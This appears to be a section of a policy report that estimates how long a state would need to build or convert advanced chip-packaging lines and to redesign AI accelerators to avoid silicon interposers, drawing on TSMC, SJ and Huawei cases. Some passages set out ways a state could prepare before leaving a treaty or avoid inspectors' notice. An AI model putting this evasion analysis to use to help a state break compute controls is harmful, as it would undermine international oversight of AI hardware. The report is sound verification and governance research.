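Judging by TSMC's recent projects, an experienced company needs about 16 months to turn an old display factory into a packaging plant with some output, and about 25 months to build a plant on an empty site and start mass production. A company that has never made a 2.5D package needs longer, mainly because it still has to learn the process once its machines are running.

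### The phases of a build

| Phase | What happens | What has to come first | What can overlap with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building shell | Builders lay foundations and put up the frame, walls and roof | A site and permits | Ordering tools, training staff |
| Cleanroom | Contractors add filtered air, pure water, gases, exhaust and power | An enclosed building | Installing tools in finished areas |
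| Tool installation | Crews connect and calibrate the machines | Clean, powered floor space | Trials of single steps |
| Process trials | Engineers run dummy dies, then real ones, and adjust the settings | One working machine for each step | Installing duplicate machines |
| Qualification | The line repeats the process with fixed settings, and engineers stress-test the packages | A stable process | Early production, at some risk |
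| Growth in volume | The company adds machines and shifts and improves the yield | Packages worth making in quantity | Developing the next design |

The first working package usually comes out during process trials. It shows that the steps can work together, but the line may still be ruining most of the chips it handles. Only later does the line reach steady volume, a predictable number of good packages every month. The central case of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs about 1,650 wafers a month for six months, so a state that has made one working package could still be a year or more from finishing its cluster.

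Overlapping the phases saves a lot of time. If a company orders its tools when building work starts, the six to nine months that most of them take to arrive add no delay. It can also develop the process on a small line elsewhere while it builds the main plant. But dust would ruin the wafers, so production tools can't go in until the air is clean. Engineers can't test the whole process until the last essential machine works, and stress tests need finished packages.

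### AP8, a converted display plant

TSMC's AP8 in Tainan is the most useful example of a conversion. Innolux, a Taiwanese display maker, closed its production line there at the end of 2023, according to TrendForce's *Innolux Sells 5.5G Factory in Tainan, Continuing Its Path Toward Transformation* (2024). TSMC announced on 15 August 2024 that it was buying the building, which has more than 96,000 square metres of floor space, for NT$17.14 billion, or about $530 million (TrendForce, *TSMC Acquires Innolux’s Plant in Southern Taiwan to Expand Advanced Packaging Capacity*, 2024). Digital Watch's *TSMC secures key facility for AI server demand* reports that TSMC wanted to avoid the lengthy environmental assessment that a new building would need.

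TSMC opened the plant on 2 April 2025, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan chip giant expands CoWoS capacity with AP8 facility* (2025). Preparing the building took about seven and a half months from the purchase. TSMC planned to start moving in machines that April and to install about 2,000 of them by the end of the year, according to TweakTown's *TSMC to begin equipment move-in at its biggest CoWoS packaging plant*. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan, Projected to Nearly Triple* (2024) cited a forecast of small-scale production by the end of 2025, about 16 months after the purchase.

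Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*, an AI-assisted news summary, forecasts that AP8 will pass 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026. That would be about 27 months after the purchase and a year after the first output. The forecast is consistent with an earlier supply-chain estimate that the floor had room for 40,000 to 50,000. These are press forecasts, not TSMC announcements, and TSMC has changed its plans for the site. In January 2026, TMTPost's *TSMC to Raise CoWoS Capacity Targets for 2026–2027* reported that AP8 would get a second plant and that both would concentrate on CoWoS.

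A state needs only a small fraction of this plant's capacity. If 40,000 wafers a month take 2,000 machines, a line for 2,000 wafers a month would take about 100. It would probably need slightly more, because it must have at least one of each type. Scaled down in proportion, the line would occupy 4,000 to 5,000 square metres, less than a football pitch. Divided among 100 machines, the earlier cost estimate of $200 million to $430 million comes to $2 million to $4.3 million per machine, which is plausible for this kind of equipment.

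Growing from almost nothing to 40,000 wafers a month in a year means adding capacity for about 3,300 wafers a month, every month. A plant that grew at a tenth of that pace would still reach about 2,000 wafers a month after six months.

AP8 was easy to convert because production there had already stopped. A state that took over a working display factory would first have to shut down and clear out the line.

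### New sites in Taiwan and the United States

TSMC began building its packaging site in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan, in May 2024, and the steel frame was taking shape by December. Suppliers were due to deliver the first tools in the third quarter of 2025, but TrendForce relayed a report that TSMC had postponed this to the fourth quarter after two accidents stopped work. *From Rice Fields to AI Chips* (tspasemiconductor) cites the local science park authority as saying that mass production began in June 2026, 25 months after construction started. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) also reports that the first plant had reached mass production by July.

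In June 2025, the head of the county government still expected mass production in 2028, TrendForce reported. TSMC beat that date by at least 18 months, so official dates for other plants could also be too cautious. TSMC's next Chiayi plant is due to receive tools in 2026 and start mass production in 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Advanced Packaging CapEx Projected to Grow 24% CAGR in 2025–27* (2026).

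Chiayi is better evidence of how long a plant takes to build than of how long a CoWoS line takes to start up, because its first phase was meant to concentrate on WMCM (wafer-level multi-chip module), a different kind of package. A silicon-interposer line might have taken longer to start up.

American schedules are slightly longer. Amkor broke ground on its campus in Peoria, Arizona, on 6 October 2025. It plans to finish the first factory in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *Amkor Technology Breaks Ground on New Semiconductor Advanced Packaging and Test Campus* (2025). In Indiana, the South Korean memory maker SK hynix began initial work on an HBM packaging plant in April 2026 and aims for mass production in the second half of 2028, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* reports.

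A tax credit may distort the American start dates. Projects qualify only if construction begins by the end of 2026, which gives companies a reason to break ground before they are ready to build at full speed.

TSMC was still applying for a permit for its own Arizona packaging plant in January 2026, according to Focus Taiwan. Its executives said in April that the plant would offer CoWoS before 2029. Until then, all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity is in Taiwan. These dates suggest that even the most experienced producer is allowing up to three years to bring the process to another country.

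The table puts these cases next to three projects by SJ Semiconductor and the newer Chinese company Silicon Integrity. Dates after 2026 are plans.

| Plant or company | Start | Machines or building ready | First output | Months from start to first output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC AP8, Tainan (conversion) | Bought August 2024 | Tools from April 2025 | Small-scale by end of 2025 (forecast) | 16 |
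| TSMC Chiayi (new site) | May 2024 | Tools from late 2025 | Mass production, June 2026 | 25 |
| Amkor, Arizona (new site) | October 2025 | Building complete mid-2027 | Early 2028 | 27–29 |
| SK hynix, Indiana (new site, HBM) | April 2026 | No date published | Second half of 2028 | 27–32 |
| SJ, first share-listing project | On provincial project list from 2023 | Ready for use December 2025 | No date published | – |
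| SJ, new Jiangyin plant | May 2026 | No date published | No date published | – |
| SJ, Shanghai plant | June 2026 | No date published | No date published | – |
| Silicon Integrity (new company) | Founded September 2020 | First tools ordered 2020 | Polymer 2.5D in low volume, 2024 | 40–51 |

SJ reports that it has now essentially finished building the capacity planned for its first project, which its prospectus put at 16,000 multi-chip wafers a month. If much of that capacity is CoWoS-class, China's existing total is probably nearer the top of the earlier range of 4,000 to 17,000 wafers a month than the central figure of 8,000.

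### What experience is worth

Once machines start arriving, experienced companies seem to need six to nine months to reach first output. TSMC allowed eight or nine months at AP8 and took about six to eight at Chiayi. Amkor has planned a similar gap between finishing its building and starting production. Most of the difference between AP8 and Chiayi therefore comes from the building, which took seven and a half months to convert at AP8 and 17 to 19 months to construct at Chiayi. The advantage of conversion may be somewhat smaller than these dates suggest, because the AP8 date is for small-scale production and the Chiayi date is for mass production.

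A newcomer might prepare its building just as quickly but would take longer after that. SJ took about two years to get from its first 2.5D trials to 1,650 wafers a month, even though it already had a bumping business.

Some of SJ's expertise came from TSMC. SJ's vice president in charge of research had spent more than ten years as a research and development manager there, according to Huajin Securities' *盛合晶微（688820.SH）* (2026).

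Jiangsu Silicon Integrity Semiconductor Technology started without a plant, so it spent much of the time before its first low-volume 2.5D package building an ordinary packaging business. In 2022, for example, it was still developing packages that mount chips on a substrate. A state with existing plants could skip that stage.

The company's silicon-interposer line is a more direct test. When its machines arrived in 2025, the company had to begin with internal trials, even though it had already qualified a polymer interposer.

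The next table gives rough estimates based on these cases. Times are measured from when every essential machine works, and "steady volume" means about 1,650 wafers a month at a usable yield.

| Company | First working package | Steady volume |
|---|---|---|
| Has made 2.5D packages before | 1–3 months | 4–8 months |
| Does bumping or fan-out work but is new to 2.5D | 4–9 months | 12–24 months |

The figures for first working packages are the less certain of the two because companies rarely announce them. An experienced company still needs at least a month because a wafer takes weeks to pass through all the steps. The upper row also assumes the company can use its old process. If it lost its recipes, or if sanctions forced it to use different machines and materials, its time would probably fall between those in the two rows.

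### Trials and qualification

Process trials are slow because engineers often can't choose the next experiment until they see the result of the last one. TSMC's customers wait about eight weeks for a wafer to get through packaging and testing. A trial wafer can skip the queues. If it takes five weeks, and engineers need another week to cut packages open and find the faults, an experienced team that needs three rounds would spend 18 weeks on trials, while a new team that needs eight rounds would spend 48.

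Those numbers of rounds are assumptions, but the second result is close to the year that SJ spent developing its process. Engineers can shorten development by practising single steps. For example, they can attach dummy dies, check the joints and try again within days, without sending a wafer through the whole line. They can also test several settings at once on different wafers. But some faults appear only when all the steps are combined. A resin that works well in a moulding trial may later bend the package so much that its solder joints stay open.

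Qualification tests add about two months if the packages pass the first time. Chipmakers commonly keep sample packages at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to see whether materials weaken or connections fail. They also heat and cool samples hundreds of times, because repeated expansion cracks solder and peels layers apart. At one or two cycles an hour, 1,000 cycles take three to six weeks. These tests can run at the same time, and the two months include preparation and analysis. If the packages fail, engineers have to fix the cause and start again.

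Extra money can't shorten a 1,000-hour test. A hotter oven would speed up some kinds of damage, but it could also melt solder or change the resin in ways that never happen in normal use, which would make the test a poor guide to how the real package holds up.

SJ Semiconductor (盛合晶微) tells investors that leading chip companies set high standards for new suppliers and take a long time to certify them. A state would be its own customer, so it could skip this certification. It could also accept a weaker reliability standard, because the normal tests are designed for products that must last for years, while a cluster might only need to finish one training run of a few months.

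The fastest option is to start production while the tests are still running. At 1,650 wafers a month, a line would process about 2,300 wafers in six weeks, nearly a quarter of what the central case needs. Each wafer holds 14 packages, so a serious flaw found in the tests could ruin about 32,000 sets of processors and memory. A state with plenty of chips might accept this risk, but one relying on a small stockpile would be wiser to wait.

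### Which plants convert best

The table compares the plants that a state might convert if its 2.5D lines were gone but the rest of its chip industry remained (starting case 3).

| Plant | Steps it can already do | Main gaps | Civilian output at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumping and fan-out lines | Bumps, polymer wiring, moulding, carrier bonding, dicing | Silicon interposers, accurate placement of large dies | Phone, radio and power chips |
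| Older chip fabs | Copper wiring, lithography, polishing | Deep vias, stitching, all the assembly steps | Car and industrial chips |
| Image-sensor fabs with TSVs | Wafer bonding, thinning, vias, fine wiring | Deeper vias, microbumps, die attachment, moulding | Cameras for phones, cars and security |
| Memory-stacking lines | Vias, microbumps, thinning, die stacking, moulding | Interposer wiring, bonding large dies, substrate mounting | HBM, which the cluster also needs |
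| Display plants | Cleanroom, utilities, coarse patterning on glass | Nearly all the 300 mm wafer tools | Television and monitor panels |

A bumping or fan-out line is probably the best starting point, especially if an older fab nearby can make the interposers. The packaging plant and the fab already do most of the steps between them, and SJ followed much the same path. If the fab can't make good interposers, the packaging plant could begin with polymer wiring, as Silicon Integrity did.

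A memory-stacking line has more of the difficult machines than any other candidate for conversion, and its staff already know how to use them. But converting it only makes sense for a state with a large stock of HBM.

TMTPost reported in January 2026 that TSMC would make a similar switch, converting a line in Chiayi to CoWoS from SoIC, its method of stacking chips directly on one another. It is unclear whether TSMC did this, because Borecraft's later summary still describes Chiayi as TSMC's largest SoIC site.

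A state would do better to use an image-sensor fab for making and thinning interposers than for the whole packaging process. These fabs make TSVs, though their vias are typically much shallower than the 100 µm needed for an interposer. They usually join whole wafers to each other, so they have little use for machines that place separate dies.

Display plants offer space and utilities but little else that a 2.5D line can use. TSMC had to bring about 2,000 machines into AP8. Innolux has reused a display plant more directly by converting an older one to package chips on large rectangular panels, according to Taipei Times' *TSMC to acquire Innolux Tainan plant for NT$17bn*. But Innolux packaged simple power and radio chips there, so the project does not show that display tools could package an accelerator with HBM.

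Civilian losses could be small in most of these cases. An older fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month would give up about 8% of them to make 1,650 interposer wafers. SJ's first project alone includes bumping for 80,000 wafers a month, so bumping 1,650 would use about 2% of that capacity. Losses would be larger if the state took over a whole building for secrecy or if interposers tied up a scarce machine, such as a plating tool.

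Display plants vary more in how hard they are to give up. The loss of AP8 as a display factory had almost no effect on consumers, since Innolux had already closed the line and smaller display plants were struggling to compete. A plant that is still busy is harder to give up. TrendForce relayed a report that Innolux's managers could not agree on whether to sell another factory, which mainly made television panels.

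### What an emergency could speed up

A government could save the most time before construction begins. SJ's board approved the Shanghai plant in November 2024, according to the company's notice to investors. *Shanghai FTZ's Lingang Special Area Attracts USD102 Billion of High-Tech Projects* (Yicai Global, 2025) reports that the company signed an agreement for the project in August 2025. It broke ground in June 2026, 19 months after the board's approval. A government with emergency powers could probably reduce those 19 months to weeks.

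Some long schedules also reflect commercial caution. The Chinese packaging company Forehope plans to build a 10.3 billion yuan plant over 96 months, which will include bumping and 2.5D lines (Tang, 2026, *China's Forehope Electronic Pops After Unveiling Plan*). A single packaging line doesn't take eight years to build, so Forehope probably wants to add buildings and machines in stages as orders arrive. The second phase of TSMC's Chiayi site, due for completion around 2031, similarly includes reservoirs and wastewater plants for a whole industrial cluster, and a small line could do without most of them.

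Priority would also speed up construction. The data centre behind Finke's proposed notice period was built in four months, which shows how quickly a large industrial building can go up, although a data centre needs no cleanroom. For a line of 100 machines, a state could put a prefabricated cleanroom inside an existing factory or warehouse, which might well take less time than the seven and a half months TSMC spent preparing AP8. Rushing also risks accidents like those at Chiayi. A government might ignore the safety rules that stopped work there, but it would still lose time if an accident damaged the building or its machines.

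Installation should also go faster on a small line. TSMC planned to install more than 200 machines a month at AP8, so similar crews could place 100 in about two weeks. Connecting and calibrating each machine takes longer than moving it in, and under an embargo the state might have to connect and calibrate them without the supplier's engineers.

Learning is harder to speed up. More money buys more test wafers and machines to try settings on, but engineers still have to wait for each wafer to go through the line before they see the results. Hiring people who have already run a 2.5D line would probably save more time than any other measure, because they would need fewer rounds of trials.

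A state could also do much of this learning before it left the treaty. If the rules still allowed 2.5D packaging for network switches or other chips that are not AI accelerators, its engineers could develop the process, qualify materials and pass the stress tests on a legal product. After withdrawal they would still need some trials with the new dies and memory, but the upper row of the estimates above would apply instead of the lower one, which could save eight months or more.

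## Which AI chip designs avoid the silicon interposer

Huawei already mass-produces an AI chip whose memory probably needs no interposer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, and that half of them will be 950PRs, which use memory similar to the kind in phones and laptops. The 950PR fetches data slowly, and Huawei sells it for running models rather than training them. But a state without enough CoWoS-class lines might accept a slower chip that it could package in an ordinary plant.

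The table lists one or two products for each alternative. Speeds are mostly the makers' own ratings, in quadrillions of 8-bit operations per second. Cerebras's figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips, so it overstates the chip's speed.

| Design | Product | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymer interposer | Amazon Trainium3 | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s | 2.5 |
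| Silicon bridges | Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 4.5 |
| Mobile-type memory | Huawei Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 1 |
| Graphics memory | Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 | 96 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 1 |
| On-chip memory | Nvidia Groq 3 | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 1.2 |
| Whole wafer | Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 125 |
| Panel-level interposer | No HBM accelerator in volume production yet | – | – | – |

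### Polymer interposers and silicon bridges

Trainium3 shows that polymer wiring is good enough for HBM. Its four memory stacks deliver 4.9 TB/s over 4,096 data wires, while Nvidia's H100 gets 3.35 TB/s on a silicon interposer.

Polymer is much worse than silicon at joining two processor dies. *Die-to-Die Interconnect Design and Simulation for 2.3D Organic Interposer Package* (2021) gives wires and gaps that are at least 0.4 µm wide in silicon and typically 2 µm wide in polymer, which allows 1,250 wires per millimetre in a silicon layer and 250 in a polymer one. Signal Integrity Journal reports that wide wires and large vias also make it hard to run links at 36 gigabits per second in polymer, partly because neighbouring signals interfere. TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Advanced Packaging (Chiplet) Analysis* describes a polymer interposer that carries about 600 GB/s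 between a CPU die and a GPU die, compared with 10 TB/s across Blackwell's silicon bridges. A state using polymer would therefore do best with one large processor die per package.

Better memory could allow more bandwidth over polymer wiring. The chip company Marvell has designed a link that carries 4.1 TB/s from a single HBM stack over such wiring, according to *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026). But the link needs a custom die at the bottom of the stack, made on an advanced logic process, which a state under sanctions would struggle to get.

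A fan-out plant can make a polymer interposer without etching deep vias or stitching exposures. *Heterogeneous Integration Using Organic Interposer Technology* (2020) describes one that Amkor was already offering as an alternative to silicon. Using polymer removes the steps that need a chip fab but leaves most of the difficult assembly. SJ is still running only small trials of polymer interposers.

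Silicon bridges also avoid the large interposer, but a fab has to make them. Intel's EMIB-T also needs an advanced substrate plant, because its bridges sit inside the package substrate. Ahmad and colleagues call EMIB-T the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large AI packages. Intel has validated it at a bump spacing of about 36 µm on packages with two reticles of silicon, and aims to certify packages with 4.5 reticles by the end of 2026. At spacings below 25 µm, each bump has so little solder that open and shorted joints become much more likely.

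Chip Scale Review (2023) describes an older design in which bridges connect each of two GPU dies to four HBM stacks. The substrate is simpler because it needs no cavities for the bridges. AMD's MI250X uses this design and has 128 GB of memory and 3.2 TB/s of bandwidth. The American supercomputer Frontier runs on more than 37,000 MI250X units, so the design works at the scale of a training cluster.

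### Ordinary memory on a standard substrate

Graphics memory makes up for having few wires by running each one faster. The RTX Pro 6000 has 512 data wires to its memory, which carry 25 gigabits per second each, or 1.6 TB/s in total. A standard substrate and circuit board can fit 512 wires, so the memory chips can sit on the board around the processor. An ordinary packaging plant can mount the processor on its substrate, and an electronics factory can assemble the board.

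This design also needs no HBM, which Epoch AI considers the main limit on Huawei's production. Its memory bandwidth is about half that of an H100 and a fifth that of a B300, and it uses more energy per bit moved.

Nvidia seems to prefer HBM when it can get it. Rubin CPX, a processor for reading long prompts, was originally planned with 128 GB of graphics memory. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo now expects it to have 168 GB of HBM4 instead, according to 李 in *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*. Reading prompts depends less on memory bandwidth than most AI work does, so the change is some evidence against using graphics memory for training, although Nvidia may have had other reasons for it.

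### How Huawei packages its Ascend chips

Huawei publishes little about its packaging, and most details come from outside analysts. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes the Ascend 910C as two identical dies with eight memory stacks. According to Wccftech, the analyst Lennart Heim concluded that the dies sit on separate silicon interposers connected through the organic substrate below.

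The published link speed fits this account. *StrataCL* (2026), which describes communication software for these systems, reports up to 540 GB/s between the 910C's two dies, about one-eighteenth of the speed in Blackwell. Each die reads its own 64 GB of HBM at 1.6 TB/s, three times the speed of its link to the other die, so for a programmer the 910C is closer to two chips than one.

The 910C therefore needs silicon interposers, but only small ones. A 910B die measures about 665 mm², according to TrendForce. Adding four memory stacks and some gaps brings the interposer to about 1,200 mm², or 1.4 reticles. By the usual formula, 39 of these fit on a wafer, enough for 19 accelerators. At 90% yield, 100,000 H100-equivalents of 910Cs would take about 7,100 wafers instead of the 9,900 in the central case.

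TechInsights took apart samples of the 910C and found processor dies from TSMC and older HBM from Samsung and SK hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

The packaging of the newer Ascend 950 is less certain. Tom's Hardware noted that Huawei calls the memory on both versions HBM but has not disclosed how it makes or packages it. Epoch AI doubts that the 950PR has true HBM, because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor dies for HBM. The chip also entered mass production when China's leading memory maker, CXMT, was making very little HBM. This evidence is persuasive, although CXMT may have designed something between HBM and conventional memory.

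Even if Epoch AI is right, the 950PR may not be a purely conventional package. It has two compute dies and what look like separate input and output dies. Huawei could be connecting these with a small interposer, bridges or polymer wiring.

The 950DT uses the same compute die with faster memory. According to TrendForce, it has 144 GB at 4 TB/s, and Huawei designed it for both training and generating text. It almost certainly needs 2.5D packaging. Two dies of about 400 mm² and four HBM stacks would fit in an area of roughly 1.6 reticles, not counting any I/O dies.

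Later Ascends will probably need larger packages. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the 950 and the 970, due in late 2028, with little improvement in transistor density. Most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. According to TrendForce, a Huawei patent suggests that a four-die processor may use silicon bridges.

### Memory on the processor itself

A processor can also keep its data in SRAM, fast memory built from the same kind of transistors as its arithmetic circuits. It then needs no HBM or interposer. Nvidia announced in August 2026 that systems based on the Groq 3, which works this way, had entered full production.

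The drawback is limited memory capacity. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's records, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs 1.6 TB before it processes any text. That would fill the memory of 20 H100s, 13 Ascend 950PRs or 3,200 Groq 3s. Each Groq 3 would hold such a small slice of the model that it would spend much of its time exchanging data with the others. Nvidia sells the Groq 3 for generating text, and nobody has publicly trained a leading model on it.

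Cerebras, an American company, avoids some of this traffic by turning a whole wafer into one processor. TSMC makes one such processor, the WSE-3, on a 5 nm process and prints wiring across the gaps where a saw would normally cut. The wafer holds 44 GB of memory, and separate memory units feed it the weights of larger models. Cerebras and its partners have trained language models with tens of billions of parameters this way, including Jais, an Arabic and English model.

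By Cerebras's rating, about 800 of its WSE-3 chips would match 100,000 H100s. That rating counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips, and without them a state would need perhaps ten times as many chips. To make them, it would need an advanced fab, circuits that route around defects, and a mounting that lets a chip over 20 cm wide expand without cracking. Few companies have tried to make chips this way, so it is a poor choice for a state that needs them quickly.

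### Panels instead of wafers

Panel-level packaging builds the wiring layer on a large rectangle, often of glass, instead of a round wafer. A common panel measures 510 by 515 mm and fits about 90 three-reticle interposers of 52 by 49.5 mm, compared with 17 on a wafer. Powertech, a Taiwanese packaging company, uses large glass panels to make polymer interposers, according to Huajin Securities. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* that TSMC is speeding up work on its own version, CoPoS.

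Large panels are hard to keep flat. Intel showed a 240 mm square test package in 2026, and Ahmad and colleagues saw that it was severely warped. Chinese display makers have useful experience with glass, but Liao's *Inside China's Advanced Packaging Rush* lists warping, filling the vias, reliability and yield among the problems they still have to solve.

Panels mainly help a company that needs very high output. A state packaging chips for one cluster would be adopting a less mature process to gain capacity it didn't need.

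### Matching the bandwidth of 100,000 accelerators

A state would need about 209,000 Ascend 950PRs, at 1.6 TB/s each, to match the total memory bandwidth of 100,000 H100s, which is 335,000 TB/s. It would need 500,000 to match 100,000 B300s. The next table shows the same calculation for the chips with on-chip memory.

| Chip | Number with equal bandwidth | Total memory | Peak speed compared with 100,000 H100s |
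|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 100,000 | 8,000 TB | 100% |
| Ascend 950PR | 209,000 | 26,800 TB | 106% |
| Groq 3 | 2,230 | 1.1 TB | 1.4% |
| WSE-3 | 16 | 0.7 TB | 2% at most |

Sixteen WSE-3s have as much memory bandwidth as 100,000 H100s, but they would train a model far more slowly because they can do at most a fiftieth as much arithmetic per second.

Memory bandwidth limits speed only when a processor is waiting for data. According to *SGEMM-cube* (2025), an H100 can do about 295 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Multiplying two *n* by *n* matrices takes 2*n*³ operations. At two bytes per number, reading both matrices and writing the result moves 6*n*² bytes, so the chip does *n*/3 operations per byte. When *n* is 4,096, that is about 1,365, far above 295, so the limit is how fast the chip can do arithmetic. The equivalent threshold for the 950PR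 is probably about 310, so memory bandwidth should not limit it here either.

When generating text for one user, by contrast, the chip reads each two-byte weight from memory for every token and does only two operations with it, or one per byte. It spends almost all its time waiting for data unless it serves hundreds of users at once.

The 950PRs match the H100s in both bandwidth and peak speed, but they would probably still train more slowly because the work is split among twice as many chips, which have to exchange more results. Epoch AI also points out that Huawei's largest systems cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. Software is another problem. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips. Those chips had HBM, so conventional packaging was not the cause.

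### Which training runs would work

The 950PR and 950DT have the same compute die, so comparing them isolates the effect of memory. The 950DT's memory is 2.5 times as fast as the 950PR's. If a 950DT spends a share *s* of its time waiting for memory, a 950PR takes 1 + 1.5*s* times as long to do the same work. The table shows how many 950PRs would replace 200,000 950DTs, which are equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. The values of *s* are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that adding chips does not reduce efficiency.

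| Time a 950DT waits for memory | Time on a 950PR | 950PRs needed | Production time at Huawei's estimated 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.15 times as long | 230,000 | 3.7 months |
| 20% | 1.3 times | 260,000 | 4.2 months |
| 50% | 1.75 times | 350,000 | 5.6 months |
| 90% | 2.35 times | 470,000 | 7.5 months |

Pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, probably belongs in the upper rows. It processes many passages at once, so it spends most of its time on large matrix multiplications. The substitution works reasonably well for pre-training, especially if the model is small enough for each group of closely linked chips to hold a full copy. Fine-tuning an existing model on text should also work.

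Reinforcement learning fits the lower rows better, because the model has to generate long answers before it can learn from them. A state with some HBM accelerators could use them to generate the answers and use conventionally packaged chips for the rest. Very large models that send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks are harder to judge, because they depend heavily on the connections between chips.

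### How long a redesign takes

The memory interface is built into the processor die, so a state can't pair a die made for HBM with graphics memory. It could mount that die on a polymer interposer instead of a silicon one, provided the die doesn't need a very fast link to a second processor. A state could therefore use a hidden stock of HBM-type processors if it had a polymer line, but not if it had only standard substrates.

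The table gives rough estimates for an experienced design team that starts after withdrawal. The estimates cover the design, test chips and corrections, but not building the packaging line or making chips in volume.

| Change | Time for hardware | Extra work on software |
|---|---|---|
| Existing die on a polymer interposer or bridges | 6–12 months | Almost none |
| New die with ordinary memory and existing processor cores | 18–24 months | A few months, mostly in parallel |
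| New design based on on-chip memory or a whole wafer | 3–4 years | A year or more |

A new die takes so long because engineers have to lay out the memory connections, check the design and then wait about four months for the fab to make test chips. If they find a serious mistake, they have to repeat these steps. Nvidia announced the graphics-memory version of Rubin CPX in September 2025, and 李 reports that production of the HBM version should start in early 2027. That is 16 to 18 months, even though Nvidia was already designing a similar processor with HBM4.

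Huawei's release schedule understates how long a chip takes to develop. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) lists major releases in late 2026, late 2027 and late 2028. Each chip takes more than a year to develop, but Huawei can release one every year because several teams work on different generations at once. Cerebras and Groq are better guides to how long an entirely new design takes, and both took roughly three to four years from their founding to a first chip.

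Software can take longer to develop than hardware. Huawei first released CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA programming software, in 2018, and it was still much less mature than CUDA when DeepSeek tried to train R2. A state would save a lot of time by keeping the same processor cores and changing only the memory.

A state avoids nearly all these delays if it finishes the design and tests the chips before it withdraws. It can then order processors immediately and send them to an ordinary packaging plant. Some companies already prepare more than one package for a chip. TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2026) found one version of Baidu's accelerator on a Chinese-made silicon interposer and another in a Samsung package.

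Inspectors would have trouble spotting a design that exists only as files, but test chips have to be made in a fab, which inspectors might be watching. A state could avoid this risk by using a chip that the treaty allows. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 uses the same processor die as its RTX 5090 gaming card, so a treaty that banned AI accelerators but allowed gaming cards could leave a suitable chip in mass production.

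## How to combine the steps into a time estimate

An accelerator needs processor dies, memory, a package substrate and time on a packaging line. A country can finish only as many accelerators as the scarcest of these allows:

finished chips per month = the smallest of processor, memory, substrate and packaging supply

Each term is the number of packages that can be made with that supply. A plant that could package 100,000 accelerators a month will finish only 20,000 if it gets enough memory for 20,000.

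The same test works for time. Suppose a state needs 12 months to get its dies and memory and 15 months to get a packaging line ready. Packaging then delays its first cluster by 3 months. If the line is instead ready after 10 months, packaging causes no delay.

### What limits China's output in 2026

Analysts disagree about which part is scarcest in China. Wilcox quotes a March 2026 report in which a Chinese brokerage argued that advanced packaging and testing "will determine the upper limit of computing power supply". By Wilcox's account, the brokerage compared packaging with fabrication, but it is unclear how it treated memory.

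Other sources name different bottlenecks. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, names lithography machines and memory production as the hard bottlenecks. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists processors, HBM and CoWoS packaging as severely constrained. Few of these sources compare all the parts of the supply chain, so their views conflict less than they seem to.

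The most careful estimates start from the supply of HBM. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected SMIC to have more than enough capacity by 2026. They calculated that Huawei could make over five million Ascend 910Cs that year if there were enough memory for every die from China's advanced fabs. They also noted that in trade talks China had asked the US to relax its controls on HBM but not on lithography tools.

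Epoch AI modelled each source of memory separately. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips it estimates for 2026, half use no HBM, 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI assumes that HBM supply limits production, and notes that its estimates would be upper bounds if packaging or processors ran short first.

Estimates of China's own HBM production in 2026 differ widely:

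| Source | HBM stacks | Stacks per chip | Chips supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 2 million | 8 | 250,000–300,000 |
| AI Frontiers | 7 million | 8 | 600,000 |
| Epoch AI | about 1.2 million, for Huawei alone | 4 | 240,000 |

The second row comes from AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*, which calls the seven million units "dies". Its arithmetic works only if they are stacks and 70% of packages survive. The 1.2 million in the last row follows from Epoch AI's chip count if 80% of packages survive, which is the yield Epoch AI uses for older Ascend chips.

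Different assumptions about timing explain much of the spread. Epoch AI treats forecasts of memory capacity as year-end figures and allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip. Together, these assumptions cut its 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Production is growing so fast that shifting it by a few months changes a calendar-year total by a factor of several.

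Even 240,000 may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. Prices also suggest a memory shortage. Huawei raised the price of its 950DT card by 20 to 50% in two months because HBM had become expensive, according to *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026).

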